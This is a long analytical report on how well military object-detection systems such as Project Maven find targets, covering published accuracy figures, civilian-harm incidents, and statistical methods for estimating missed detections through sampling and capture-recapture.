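In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms the Americans used couldn't at first recognise tanks, or objects in snow. They also couldn't tell when a tank had lost its turret, so the Americans couldn't use them to assess battle damage. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that "detection scores" fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms, which Manson says sometimes happened overnight. The scores eventually recovered.

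A detection score could mean recall, the share of known tanks that the algorithm found, or the confidence it assigned to each tank. Such low scores would also be a problem under the second meaning, because those tanks might never reach an analyst.

Whatever the scores measured, the accounts from the Philippines and Ukraine are the best public evidence that Maven's detectors have at times missed most of the objects in view. People knew about the failure in Ukraine partly because they knew the tanks were there, since a column of armour on a main road is hard to overlook. If the same algorithm had missed a few launchers in a wood, its developers might have had no reason to retrain it.

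*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, the hypothetical strip of 250 square kilometres would have 2,500 false alarms. Judging them would take more than an hour at the speed of the annotators in the experiment with everyday photographs, and a unit with that workload would be tempted to raise the detector's threshold.

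The review also reports that in 2021 and 2022 the programme reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. It doesn't state what measure the programme used to compare them. If the programme used precision, it could have chosen algorithms that flagged only the most obvious vehicles.

Poor labels may have affected some of the early tests. Service members first labelled the training images as volunteers, and Manson says their work was inconsistent. Some were so fed up that they wrote expletives on the imagery. Commercial firms then took over, with varying success, and NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. If the test labels were as poor as the training labels, testers would have had trouble telling a detector's errors from the labellers'.

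The most recent public comments on performance concern ships. From 2023 the programme collected images of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Bateman that the algorithm could do so "sometimes", and told The Wire China that accuracy was still below what anyone would want, but she gave no percentage. On a vessel with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

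The table lists the published figures and what each one seems to measure.

| Figure | System and imagery | Reported by | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 80% (2017) | Maven, drone video, Middle East | Government Executive, probably from Maven's own team | Undefined, possibly correct labels |
| More than half of detections wrong (early years) | Maven, drone video | Kraus, from Manson's book | Precision below 50% |
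| About 25% (described in 2021) | Air Force experiment, missiles seen from above | Simpson, to Defense One | Undefined |
| 70%, falling to 30% | Maven, Afghanistan and the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book | Undefined "success rate" |
| 10% to 30% (2022) | Maven, Ukraine, before retraining | Manson, to The Wire China | Undefined "detection scores" |
| Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Maven, Ukraine | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book | False alarms by area |
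| 60%, or 30% in snow, against 84% for people (2024) | Maven and soldiers, tanks in several types of imagery | Bloomberg, as summarised on Nordot | Recall or classification accuracy |

Both figures with a clear meaning concern false alarms, which a unit can count from its review log.

### Incidents

The best-known stories about individual detections describe objects that the software found and people missed or were slow to notice. In one, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a live raid. In another, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

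The shepherd test is good evidence that the software can be much faster than a person, but weak evidence about recall, because the team chose the video after an analyst had already found the shepherd in it. If both the analyst and the software had missed him, the team would have had no reason to run the test.

The gravest incident occurred in October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

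Three men were in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book in 2026.

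A performance test would count Maven's detection at Barisha as a success because there was a vehicle, but the label "vehicle" doesn't identify the people inside or what they are doing. If the software had missed the vehicle, as the human observers had, the men might well have reached home. Higher recall can protect civilians when the detector finds a shepherd and someone stops the strike, but it can also endanger them when people treat whatever the detector finds as hostile.

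During the American withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a drone strike conducted without any assistance from Maven killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team later claimed that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That depends partly on how reliably a detector would have flagged the civilians in the video, and on whether anyone would have acted on the flags.

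The officer who described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept." illustrates another danger, approving a false alarm. According to GZERO Media, he was sceptical of the system at first but later changed his mind. That may have been reasonable if most of the flags he saw were correct, but he couldn't have learned from them how many targets the detector missed.

### Why reports of individual machine misses are scarce

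Public accounts describe broad failures, such as difficulty with tanks in snow, but rarely a specific object that Maven missed and a person later found. Such reports would be rare if detectors had good recall, but also if they had poor recall and their misses almost never became known.

A lack of news stories about misses may be weak evidence that a detector misses few objects. In the invented case from earlier, a detector missed either 100 or 2,400 objects. If one miss in 10,000 led to a news story, the chance of no stories would be 99% with 100 misses and 79% with 2,400, so the lack of stories would barely help to tell the two apart. If one miss in 100 led to a story, the chance of no stories would be 37% with 100 misses and practically zero with 2,400, so the lack of stories would be strong evidence that the detector had missed only 100.

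The share of misses that get publicly reported is unknown but probably low. Most analysts who work through a queue of flags don't search the rest of the imagery or hear about missed objects from another source. An analyst watching live video might spot a car that the detector didn't box, but that is an ordinary part of the job and unlikely to become a story. People are much more likely to remember a case in which the detector found something that several people had missed.

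The choice of sources may matter too. Kraus wonders whether leaders of military projects sometimes gave Manson a curated view. But Manson's sources were willing to share embarrassing errors, such as clouds labelled as school buses and trees labelled as people, which they could see on the screen. The misses they described, in the Philippines and Ukraine, were so widespread that anyone who knew what was on the ground would have noticed them.

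On this evidence, we can infer very little about recall from the shortage of reports about individual misses. Detectors may now do much better in terrain where developers have retrained them, but the shortage isn't enough to show that.

### Official statements and the Iran campaign

American officials have said much more about how many targets the system produces than about how many it misses. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had raised it to 5,000. In Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps passed along 267 potential targets on its busiest day, according to Kraus.

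These numbers could rise because of better recall, but also because of more imagery, a lower threshold, faster approval or more enemy vehicles in the open.

Reports on the 2026 war with Iran also emphasize speed and the number of targets. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson told Hendrix that the total was over 12,000 by early April. The command said it was using a variety of AI tools, which sometimes cut processes from days or hours to seconds. It didn't name Maven, but Manson reports that Maven was one of them. She also cautions that the pace of strikes may not be due to AI.

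The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). None of these accounts attributes an error in the campaign to an object a detector missed, but that is no more reassuring than the lack of individual stories about misses in earlier wars.

Air Force Times mentions the strike on a school in Minab while discussing why Ukrainian drone companies leave the final decision to a human operator. A strike on a school can result from old target data or from a missed detection. If a target list still describes a building as a barracks after it has become a school, the list is wrong even if every detector works perfectly. To establish a missed detection, an investigator would have to compare recent imagery with the saved flags and find that a detector meant to find people had not flagged visible children. If nobody ran the detector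 on a recent image, there was no detector miss, although there may have been a serious failure to look.

### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

The only public analysis of outcomes before and after Maven's arrival concerns civilian harm. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of an article for The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven's introduction in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. It uses records of alleged American strikes there since 2007, kept by Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties. The table gives Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, with deaths per strike calculated from it.

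| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Much of the increase in deaths was proportional to the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

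Shabibi argues that the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's aims, which include finding more targets and attacking them faster. He finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But he also names other causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The previous rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, describes the same changes. Each change could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without AI.

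The date Maven was introduced is also a poor guide to when the military began to rely on it. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first. If so, some of the strikes in the second period can't have depended on it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi couldn't separate them from the rest. He considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

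The death counts are uncertain too. In February 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported that Airwars estimated 71 to 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, while the US military's Africa Command acknowledged two. The minimum figures in the newer analysis total 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars must have added deaths or changed how it classified them.

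Even a perfect count of civilian deaths would not give the detectors' recall. Civilians can die because a detector missed them, because it found them and someone mistook them for fighters, or because a commander knew they were there and struck anyway. A detector might also miss most of the fighters in an area without changing the number of civilians killed. To connect a death with a miss, an investigator would need the video from before the strike and the detector's flags on that video.

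### Figures that remain unpublished

Several numbers that would make the published percentages meaningful are missing from the public record:

- the number of visible objects in any of the tests, by class;
- the threshold, and the number of false alarms at that threshold;
- recall for each class in each region, with a margin of error;
- how often analysts search imagery in which the detector flagged nothing, and what they find there.

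Maven's classified budget and its exemption from freedom-of-information requests make it hard for outsiders to learn more. The programme may hold some recall figures internally. But according to Manson, its first chief, Drew Cukor, sent minimally tested systems into active wars because he believed that using them there was the only way to improve them. Recall may therefore never have been measured for some early deployments.

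## Estimating misses by sampling imagery the detector left unflagged

The most direct way to measure a detector's misses is to search some of the imagery it left unflagged. A unit draws tiles at random from that imagery, has people search them without seeing the detector's output, and scales up the count to all the unflagged tiles. If they find 3 tanks in a sample of 3,000 tiles from 1,000,000, the detector probably missed about 1,000. A log of accepted and rejected flags does not include these misses. But wanted objects are so rare in unflagged imagery that people may have to search tens of thousands of empty tiles to show that recall is high.

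### The elusion test

Lawyers have the same problem with documents. In a large lawsuit, a company may have to search millions of files for those relevant to the case. Software selects the files most likely to be relevant, and lawyers read only those. To find out what the software missed, the lawyers can read a random sample of the files it did not select.

Elusion is the share of those files that are relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines it as FN/(FN + TN), false negatives divided by everything the search set aside. Courts have penalised parties whose searches fell short of their stated targets.

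For imagery, let N₀ be the number of unflagged tiles, n the number that people search, k the number of objects they find, and A the number of accepted flags. Then

estimated misses = N₀ × k/n

estimated recall = A / (A + N₀ × k/n)

Recall can be low even when elusion is low. If analysts confirm 800 flagged tanks, and 1,000 of the 1,000,000 unflagged tiles each contain one missed tank, elusion is only 0.1% but recall is 44%.

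Legal reviewers have often confused elusion with recall. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, which led to what *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that describing a sample by its margin of error wrongly implies that the same margin applies to recall. In the example, an error of two percentage points across 1,000,000 tiles is 20,000 missed objects, which would put recall at 4%. The margin is much smaller when a sample contains almost nothing relevant, but even if none of the 2,399 sampled tiles contained an object, we could conclude only that recall was at least 39%.

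### How many tiles people have to search

The invented detector from earlier raised 1,000 flags, and analysts accepted 800 of them. Suppose it also left 1,000,000 tiles unflagged, equivalent to about 635 satellite strips like the one in the first example. People search 3,000 of these tiles, chosen at random, and find no missed objects.

The estimate of recall is then 100%, but the detector may still have missed many objects. If a share p of the tiles held an object, the chance that all n sampled tiles would be empty is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of an empty sample is

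p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 3,000 unflagged tiles contains no missed objects, then by the rule of three, at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of all unflagged tiles hold one, with 95% confidence. In a million unflagged tiles, that is at most 1,000 tiles. If each of those holds one missed object and analysts found 800 objects in the flagged imagery, recall is at least 800/1,800, or 44%.

The table shows how the result changes if people find one or more objects. The lower limits on recall have 95% confidence.

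| Objects found in 3,000 tiles | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Misses, upper limit | Recall, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 | 333 | 71% | 1,580 | 34% |
| 2 | 667 | 55% | 2,100 | 28% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 44% | 2,580 | 24% |

Even this rough result is a big improvement on the log. If the detector had missed 2,400 objects, people searching 3,000 tiles would find about seven on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. At a hasty ten seconds a tile, the search takes a little over eight hours.

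Showing that recall is high takes much longer. For recall of at least 90%, the detector can have missed no more than 88 objects, and ruling out more than that takes about 33,700 empty tiles, or 94 hours of searching. If R is the recall the unit wants to demonstrate, the number of empty tiles is approximately

n = 3 × N₀ × R / (A × (1 − R))

For the same detector, that means about 3,750 tiles to show 50% recall, 15,000 to show 80% and 71,000 to show 95%.

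A good detector can easily fail such a test. If its true recall is 95%, it has missed 42 objects, and there is only a 24% chance that a sample of 33,700 tiles will contain none of them. A unit could decide in advance to allow up to three missed objects in the sample, but it would then need about 87,000 tiles, and this detector would still fail about half the time.

The sample has to be so large because tanks are rare. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives an invented example in which software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the other 70,000 and find none that are relevant, so the software missed at most 853. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 that are relevant, so at least 4,983 of the 30,000 are relevant. Recall is therefore at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85%, after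 reading 800 sentences. Because about a fifth of the selected sentences were relevant, 853 misses are comparatively few, but in the tank example they would outnumber the tanks that the detector found.

Choosing tiles more cleverly can't avoid the need to search so many without further assumptions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits meant to show that fewer than m objects were missed. They prove that if an audit passes a detector with m or more misses at most 5% of the time, and a perfect detector at least 95% of the time, it must search at least 0.9 × N₀/m unflagged tiles on average when the detector is perfect. An audit that searched fewer would too often overlook m objects scattered at random. Showing 90% recall here takes at least about 10,100 tiles on average, even if the audit also checks every flag and uses each result to choose the next tile. A simple random sample without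 replacement takes about 33,100.

A unit can reduce the work by limiting its claim about recall to certain areas. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged tiles surround known bases, where analysts have accepted 400 flags. If analysts sampled about 1,290 of those tiles and found them all empty, they could conclude that recall there was at least 90%. The review would take under four hours, but the result would not apply elsewhere. Making a separate claim for every region takes much more work. If the million tiles and 800 accepted flags were divided equally among ten regions, showing 90% recall in each would take about 28,300 empty tiles per region, or 283,000 in all.

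### What the calculation assumes

The calculations above assume at most one missed object in each tile. If a sample turns up no objects, that puts an upper limit on how many tiles contain missed objects, but not on how many objects each tile contains. If missed tanks are parked in groups of ten, 1,000 tiles could hold 10,000 tanks, and recall could be as low as 7%. A unit can avoid this problem by measuring the share of places with tanks that the detector found, but that differs from recall for individual tanks.

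Neighbouring tiles also overlap in the example, so one missed tank might appear in two of them. For the audit, the software should either cut the imagery into tiles that don't overlap or count each tank only in the tile that contains its centre.

The detector can also miss a tank in a tile where it flagged something else, and a sample of unflagged tiles leaves these misses out. There are at most 1,000 flagged tiles here, so analysts could search each one completely and add any missed tanks to the total.

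A unit also has to settle on the detector and its threshold before anyone looks at the sample. If developers retrain the detector on the tanks that searchers found, it will probably find those tanks next time, and testing it on the old sample will make it look better than it is. They can use the old sample to improve the detector, but they need a new sample to test it.

The same bias can arise when a unit uses a sample to set the threshold. Suppose searchers find ten tanks in a random sample of all the imagery, and the unit lowers the threshold until the detector flags nine of them. The unit might then claim 90% recall, but the true figure would average only 9/11, or 82%, because the unit stopped at the first threshold that reached 90% on the sample. Lewis and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in legal review, where teams often keep reading until their estimate of recall passes the target.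 They propose stopping rules that account for this bias, including one that also gives a confidence interval.

### When searchers overlook objects

The calculation also assumes that the people searching the sample find every visible object. If they find only a share s, the unit has to divide both the estimated number of misses and its upper limit by s. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the upper limit remains valid as long as searchers have at least a chance s of finding each object. The table applies this correction to the invented detector.

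| Share of objects that searchers find | Misses, upper limit after 3,000 tiles with no finds | Recall, lower limit | Tiles with no finds needed to show 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 44% | 33,700 |
| 90% | 1,111 | 42% | 37,400 |
| 70% | 1,429 | 36% | 48,100 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 29% | 67,400 |

The lower rows may be more realistic, since people overlook more objects when they are rare, as in Wolfe's luggage experiments. Even professional image labelers miss objects. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimates that the original labels of one object-detection dataset omitted 18% to 49% of the objects, depending on which objects counted.

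Searchers who use another detector for help could again miss objects that the detector doesn't flag. In the same paper, detectors proposed missing labels and people checked them. This was quicker than drawing every box by hand, but up to 44% of the missing labels remained undetected, mainly because the detectors had never put a box there.

The share of objects that searchers find, s, also has to apply to the objects that the detector missed. Searchers may find 95% of tanks in the open and almost none under netting, and the tanks under netting are the ones most likely to be in unflagged tiles. A unit that used 95% for s would greatly underestimate its misses. Double searches and planted targets can help measure s.

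Searchers can also report tanks that aren't there. In a sample of 3,000 tiles, three mistaken finds would add 1,000 tanks to the estimate of misses. The upper limit on misses would still be valid, but higher than necessary. A second analyst can check a handful of finds in minutes, so there is little reason to leave the mistakes in.

### Stratifying by score or terrain

If some unflagged tiles are more likely to hold a missed object, searching more of those tiles can improve the estimate. In a stratified sample, the software divides the tiles into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Adding up the strata gives the total:

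estimated misses = sum over strata of (tiles in the stratum × objects found ÷ tiles searched)

The detector's scores are a convenient way to group the tiles. Suppose the highest-scoring box in each of 20,000 unflagged tiles scored between 0.2 and the threshold of 0.5, and these tiles hold 160 missed tanks. The other 980,000 tiles hold 40. The unit doesn't know these numbers in advance and can search only 3,000 tiles.

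A simple random sample would include about 60 tiles from the first group, and people would probably find one tank or none in them. The estimate would have a standard deviation of about 260 tanks, which is more than the 200 tanks there are to count. Searching 1,500 tiles from each group instead would reduce the standard deviation to about 170.

The best division, called Neyman allocation, samples tiles from each group in proportion to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its tiles that hold a missed object. Sampling about 670 tiles from the first group and 2,330 from the second gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 150. A simple random sample would need 9,300 tiles to be as precise. The unit has to guess p beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot sample, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise.

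The best sample draws mostly from the low-scoring group, even though that group holds only a fifth of the missed tanks, because the group is so large that a small error in its estimated rate of missed tanks changes the estimated total a lot.

Searching too few low-scoring tiles can also weaken the lower limit on recall. If people searched 1,500 tiles from each group, they would expect to find 12 tanks in the first group and probably none in the second, low-scoring group. With those results and the 5% error split equally between the groups, the detector could have missed up to 280 tanks in the first and 2,410 in the second, which gives a lower limit of 23% on recall. A simple random sample of 3,000 tiles would have a 55% chance of containing no tanks here, and that result would give a lower limit of 44%.

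When an enemy is hiding its vehicles, it can be better to group the tiles by terrain, because those groups don't depend on the detector having detected anything. A unit might search more tiles in woods, in towns or beside fresh tracks, where detectors do badly or a commander would hide a launcher.

### Sampling in proportion to score

Instead of sorting tiles into a few groups, software can give each tile its own chance of selection. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, developed this approach for counting objects in large image collections. They built on *IS-COUNT* (2021), in which Meng and colleagues chose satellite tiles using outside information such as population density. DISCount uses a detector's output instead, as follows:

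1. The detector gives each tile s an expected number of objects, g(s). The sum over all tiles is G.
2. The software draws n tiles, each time choosing tile s with probability g(s)/G.
3. People search each chosen tile and record the true number of objects, f(s).
4. The software divides f(s) by g(s) for each tile, averages the results and multiplies by G:

estimated total = G × (1/n) × sum of f(s)/g(s)

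Dividing by g(s) corrects for the unequal chances of selection. A tank in a tile with an expected count of 0.3 adds 1/0.3, or about 3.3, to the sum. A tank in a tile with an expected count of 0.03 adds about 33, because the software was one-tenth as likely to choose that tile.

To count misses, a unit would apply the method to unflagged tiles and could base each tile's g on the scores of its boxes below the detector's threshold. Suppose those scores add up to 600 and people search 300 tiles. They find 24 tanks in tiles with a g of 0.3 and two in tiles with a g of 0.03. Dividing each count by its g gives 80 and 66.7, which add up to 146.7. The estimate is 600 × 146.7/300, or about 293 missed tanks.

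Perez and colleagues tested DISCount on bird roosts in weather-radar records and on buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia. The detectors' totals were wrong by about 149% for the birds and 136% for the buildings. DISCount needed about a third as many samples as simple random sampling to bring the error down to 20%.

The paper also reports a 9- to 12-fold saving in labelling work, which would not carry over to counting misses. That figure assumes that people only verify the detector's boxes, which takes 9 seconds each, rather than find and draw boxes themselves, which takes 34.5. Verifying boxes can't reveal an object the detector didn't box, so an audit of misses could achieve the threefold saving at best. Even that may be optimistic. Damaged buildings are far more common than missed tanks, and the "true" bird counts came from detections that people had screened and corrected,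 so they may have left out roosts the detector missed.

### Objects with scores near zero

DISCount's estimate is correct on average only if every tile that contains an object has some chance of being selected. If the detector placed no boxes in a tile, the tile's detector count, g, is zero, so the software would never select it and the estimate would leave out any objects there. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every tile's count to prevent this.

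A very small chance of selection isn't much better than none. Suppose there are also 150 tanks under netting, each in a separate tile with a g of 0.0001. In over 99% of audits, none of these tiles would be among the 300 that people search, so the estimate would leave out all 150 tanks. In the rest, each tank found would add 20,000 to the estimate. The average over many audits would be right, but a unit that ran one audit would almost certainly get an answer that was much too low or far too high.

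The unit would not see the problem in the confidence interval, because the software calculates the interval from the tiles people searched. Perez and colleagues found that their 95% confidence intervals contained the true bird count at most about 80% of the time, even with an improved formula. They note that the variance can be easy to underestimate when a few weights are very large.

Adding 0.001 to every tile's score would raise the chance of sampling at least one tile with a netted tank to only about 3%. It would also make more than 60% of the draws effectively random, which would remove much of the saving. A simple random sample needs about 20,000 tiles for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 150 tanks.

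The detector's scores can reduce the work of counting tanks that it almost flagged, but they can't help find tanks that it scored as empty ground. A sensible audit would use the scores to choose part of the sample and choose a large share of the tiles at random or by terrain. It should report the two results separately, since a combined figure could hide how little the unit knows about the low-scoring tiles.

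### Newer methods that choose tiles as they go

More recent methods, called active testing, update the choice of what to label as results come in. As *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a second model predicts which examples would be most informative, people label those, and the second model learns from the labels. A simple average of the results would be biased because the examples are not a random sample. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a weighted average called LURE that removes the bias.

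Hamilton and colleagues adapted this to counting in a method called Active Measurement. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes it as combining model predictions with sampling in which nobody labels the same item twice. According to *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), it updates the predictions during the search and can estimate totals such as the number of birds in a collection. In an imagery audit, the software could choose more tiles beside forest roads after an analyst finds two tanks beside one.

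Such a method might find a new type of hiding place faster than fixed sampling would, but only after somebody finds the first tank there. The lower limit that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved also applies to choosing tiles adaptively.

Active methods may not be worth the extra complexity. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested them for estimating average human ratings from a limited number of labels. Their apparent advantage changed when they were compared with a sample stratified into ten groups by score instead of a simple random sample. A unit considering an active method should first compare it with plain stratification on imagery that people have already searched completely.

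### Pooled testing

Pooled testing comes from disease control. When an infection is rare, a laboratory can mix blood from several people and test the mixture. If the result is negative, one test has cleared everyone in the pool.

Rushil Anirudh and Pavan Turaga applied this to missed pedestrians in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*. Their system cuts the unflagged parts of photographs into patches about the size of a pedestrian, averages two random patches into one blended picture, and asks a person whether it contains a pedestrian. The person continues until n blended pictures have contained one. If that takes T pictures, each made from s patches, the estimated share of patches with a missed pedestrian is

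p = 1 − (1 − n/T)^(1/s)

Suppose a person finds the second pedestrian in the 50th picture. With two patches in each picture, the chance p that a patch contains a pedestrian is 1 − (1 − 2/50)^(1/2), or about 2%. If there are 10,000 unflagged patches, the detector missed about 200 pedestrians.

Anirudh and Turaga stopped after two finds, usually after looking at less than 2% of the images. But an estimate based on two finds is very uncertain. In the example, the 95% range for the number of missed pedestrians runs from about 25 to 560. Anirudh and Turaga's estimates were close to the truth on simpler photographs and too low on crowded street scenes, where people varied in size and often hid one another.

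The researchers also simulated the human answers using existing labels, so the experiment didn't test whether people can spot a pedestrian in a blended picture. Blending would be a serious problem for a tank that covers 14 by 7 pixels, because averaging it with another tile halves its contrast with the ground. If people find 90% of tanks in ordinary tiles but only 45% in blended pairs, they find no more tanks per picture viewed by using blended pairs. Showing two tiles side by side would preserve the contrast, but searching both would probably take about twice as long as searching one.

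### Mixing sampled tiles into ordinary work

An analyst who receives a folder called "unflagged tiles" knows that the detector found nothing in them. After a few hundred empty tiles, the analyst will probably start to skim. Any objects the analyst then overlooks won't be counted as misses, which would make the detector look better than it is.

Adding these tiles to the normal queue of flags wouldn't solve the problem, because a tile without a box would stand out. The unit needs a separate search task in which no tile has a box and the analyst doesn't know which ones the detector flagged. It could work like this:

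1. Software draws the random sample and saves the list before anyone sees the tiles.
2. It adds some flagged tiles, removes their boxes and scores, and shuffles everything together. Every tile has the same size and format, and flagged objects can appear anywhere in it, not just in the centre.
3. Analysts get a small batch each shift and mark every wanted object they see.
4. A second analyst checks each find without knowing whether the detector flagged it.
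5. Software uses the saved list to separate the two kinds of tile, and only the randomly drawn unflagged ones count towards the estimate of misses.

For a sample of 3,000 unflagged tiles, the software might add 375 flagged ones. If 80% of those contain a real object, about one tile in eleven will have something to find, which should help analysts stay alert. Over 30 days, they would review about 113 tiles a day, which takes 19 minutes at ten seconds each. The flagged tiles also provide a rough check on how well analysts search, but it probably overstates their performance because the detector could find those objects too.

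Analysts should know that the task includes tiles the detector cleared, but not which ones. They shouldn't be able to skip or swap difficult tiles, since those may be where the detector fails. If cloud covers part of a tile, they should record that so nobody counts the hidden ground as searched. When someone finds a missed launcher, the unit should report it immediately, without waiting for the audit to finish.

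## Estimating misses with a second search, known targets or later evidence

Searching a random sample of unflagged tiles is slow because nearly all of them are empty. A unit can also measure misses by comparing the detector's flags with objects known from another source, such as ships located by their transponders, vehicles parked on a test range, launchers that later fire, or objects found in a separate search of the same imagery. These objects are rarely a random sample of all the objects in the imagery, so the detector's recall on them may differ from its recall on the rest.

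### Two searches of the same mountains

Archaeology provides an example of a second search. *Eyes of the machine* (Zimmer-Dauphinee, VanValkenburgh and Wernke, 2023) compared two searches for ruined buildings in satellite images of the southern Peruvian highlands. Trained experts did one search for GeoPACHA, a project that maps archaeological sites in the Andes. A neural network did the other, after the team trained it on 298 examples of ruins to decide whether a square of ground 77 metres on a side contained one. The searches overlapped on about 3,000 square kilometres.

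The experts had recorded 844 sites in that area, and the network flagged 453 of them. The team looked again at the other 391 and found that 102 were not visible in the network's images, because of cloud, shadow or destruction, or because the experts had taken them from published works. The remaining 289 were visible, so the network had missed them.

The network also flagged 1,031 places that the experts had not recorded. On review, 315 of them contained ruins, and 716 were false alarms, mostly modern buildings, rocks and other natural features.

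| | Network found | Network missed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found | 453 | 289 |
| Experts missed | 315 | Unknown |

If there had been no expert survey and reviewers had only accepted or rejected the network's flags, their log would contain 1,484 flagged places, 768 accepted and 716 rejected, for a precision of 52%. (It would have more rows if the network flagged several squares of one large site.) The log would not include the 289 sites that only the experts found.

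Zimmer-Dauphinee and colleagues calculate that the network found 73% of the 1,057 sites known from either search and the experts found 70%. They give the network's total as 766 sites, although 453 and 315 add up to 768. The difference hardly matters, but 73% fits 768 slightly better.

### Estimating what both searches missed

The 73% leaves out any site that neither search found. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how many sites both searches missed. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

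*Eyes of the machine* doesn't include this calculation, but its counts are enough to make it:

1. The experts found 742 visible sites, and the network found 453 of those, or 61%.
2. Assume that the searches were independent, meaning that the network was just as likely to find a site whether or not the experts had found it. It then also found 61% of the sites that the experts missed.
3. It found 315 of the sites that the experts missed, so there were about 315/0.61, or 516, of them.
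4. That leaves 516 − 315 = 201 sites that both searches missed.

In symbols, let a be the number of objects that both searches found, b the number that only the people found, and c the number that only the detector found. If the searches were independent, then

missed by both = b × c / a = 289 × 315 / 453 = 201

detector's recall = a / (a + b) = 453 / 742 = 61%

The area would then hold about 1,258 visible sites, of which the network found 61% and the experts 59%. If the assumption holds, the 95% margin of error from chance is about 46 sites either way.

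This is far from what the archaeologists expected. They acknowledge that both searches may have missed some sites, but expect the number to be very small. The table shows what different numbers of missed sites would imply about the network.

| Sites missed by both | Share of the experts' finds that the network found | Share of the experts' misses that the network found | Network's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
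| 0 | 61% | 100% | 73% |
| 20 | 61% | 94% | 71% |
| 100 | 61% | 76% | 66% |
| 201 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 | 61% | 44% | 53% |
| 600 | 61% | 34% | 46% |

If only 20 sites remained unfound, the network would have found 94% of the sites that the experts missed but only 61% of the sites that they found. It would have to be much better at finding sites that people overlook than sites that people see. The recall of 73% requires an even stronger assumption, that the network found every site the experts missed.

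That is possible, because people and software can have different weaknesses. Many sites in the area are herders' farmsteads, and the experts had to record one if part of it looked abandoned. Zimmer-Dauphinee and colleagues suggest that after viewing many modern farmsteads, the experts may have grown tired or unsure what counted as abandoned. The network doesn't get tired, but it had no training on large forts and corrals, which account for about 20 of the experts' sites. If the network missed all 20, leaving them out reduces the estimate of sites missed by both from 201 to 187.

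### Shared blind spots

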